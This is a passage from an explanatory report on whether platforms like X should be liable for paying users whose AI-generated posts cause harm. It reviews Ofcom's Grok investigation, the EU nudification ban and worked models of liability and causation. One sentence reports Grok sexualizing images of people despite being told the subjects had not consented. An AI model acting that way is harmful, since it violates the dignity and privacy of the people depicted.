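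The regulator, Ofcom, cited Section 9 among other provisions when it opened a case against X on January 12, 2026. But the Act does not cover every chatbot. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that coverage depends on whether a service lets users interact, offers search or produces pornography. In February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert. In a case like this, the platform that publishes the output may have to answer to Ofcom while the model's developer does not.

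Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some pornography on X remained accessible to users who had not proved they were adults. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it. On October 14, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from such material, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. It had issued no findings by early December, and it has not said whether it is examining X's payments. The same month, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Grok was still sexualizing pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

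Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers or payment companies to stop serving a platform. This could cut off the income that funds payouts. Civitai's response to pressure from payment companies suggests the threat would be powerful.

### Do these laws deter misuse?

The little direct evidence available is discouraging about laws aimed at users. According to Fontana and colleagues, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) studied three forums where people make sexual fakes and found that a new American regulation did not suppress this activity. People on specialized forums are probably more committed than someone who tries a trend on X for a few dollars, so a law might still deter casual users. The study also doesn't show how a deployer would respond to liability for its payouts.

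The EU's ban is too new to judge. Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU when the ban came into force, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Enforcement against small foreign sites is a familiar problem. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a parliamentary committee, calls recovering fines from overseas sites with no assets in Britain "particularly challenging". Ofcom also can't get a site blocked just because it hasn't paid a fine. A large platform that sells advertising in a country has more to lose than a small foreign site does.

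Platforms seem to respond when they face liability themselves. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported nonconsensual sexual content to X. Reports that described it as nonconsensual led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints led to fast removals. American copyright law can make a platform liable if it ignores a valid complaint. No comparable federal duty existed for intimate images until the Take It Down Act, which came after the audit. The audit concerned removal, not payment, but it suggests that a platform's own legal exposure can matter more than its written rules.

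### Should the deployer pay for the harm?

The main argument for liability is that it makes the deployer bear harm that would otherwise fall on people like the teacher. In the earlier model, a platform that bore a tenth of the harm would pay users $8.50 for each cruel post, while one that bore two-thirds would pay nothing. The deployer also sets the payout and can usually change it more cheaply than anyone else could prevent the misuse.

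However, ordinary lawsuits might not shift much of the harm to the platform. If only one victim in 20 sued and won full compensation for the $30 of harm in that model, the platform would owe an average of $1.50 per post. Its share of the harm would rise from 10% to 15%, and its most profitable payout would fall only to $7.75. A court would have to award 20 times the harm in each successful case to make up for the victims who never sue.

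Causation is an even harder problem. Suppose a platform would have 100 abusive posts a month without payouts and has 140 with them. The payouts caused 40 of these, but nobody can tell which. Each victim can show only a 29% chance that payouts caused the post that targeted her, and a civil court normally requires more than 50%, so all 140 claims could fail. If payouts instead raised the total to 250, the chance would be 60% and all 250 victims could win, including the 100 who would have been targeted anyway. Victims would struggle to prove even the totals, because the platform holds the records.

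If a company has a legal duty to assess risks, a regulator can penalize it for never examining its payouts, and doesn't have to trace any particular post to a payment. The weakness is that the company writes its own assessment. X's reports left out Grok altogether, and regulators have investigated for most of a year without reaching a decision.

Liability could also take money from people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a satirical post brings a platform $2 in income, and there is a 10% chance that a court will find it unlawful and award $30. The expected damages are $3, so the platform would do better to drop the post, even though it is probably legal. Researchers who test models could also lose income if a law penalized every payment for a forbidden output, because bug bounties pay for such outputs. The law would need an exception for private reports to the developer.

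The DSA offers creators some protection against mistakes. A platform that restricts someone's payments because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must give reasons, and all but small platforms must let the person appeal. These rights don't help if a platform responds to the risk of lawsuits by paying less for all political humor, because it hasn't made a decision about any one person's post.

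A narrower rule would require deployers to surrender their own income from posts that a court or regulator finds unlawful. In the example, the platform would risk an average of only 20 cents on the satirical post, so it would have good reason to leave the post up. Nobody would need to prove that the payout had caused the misuse. But the rule would deter less than full liability. If courts and regulators caught half of the unlawful posts, a platform that earned $20 from each would still keep an average of $10 per post. Victims would also receive nothing unless the law gave them the surrendered money.
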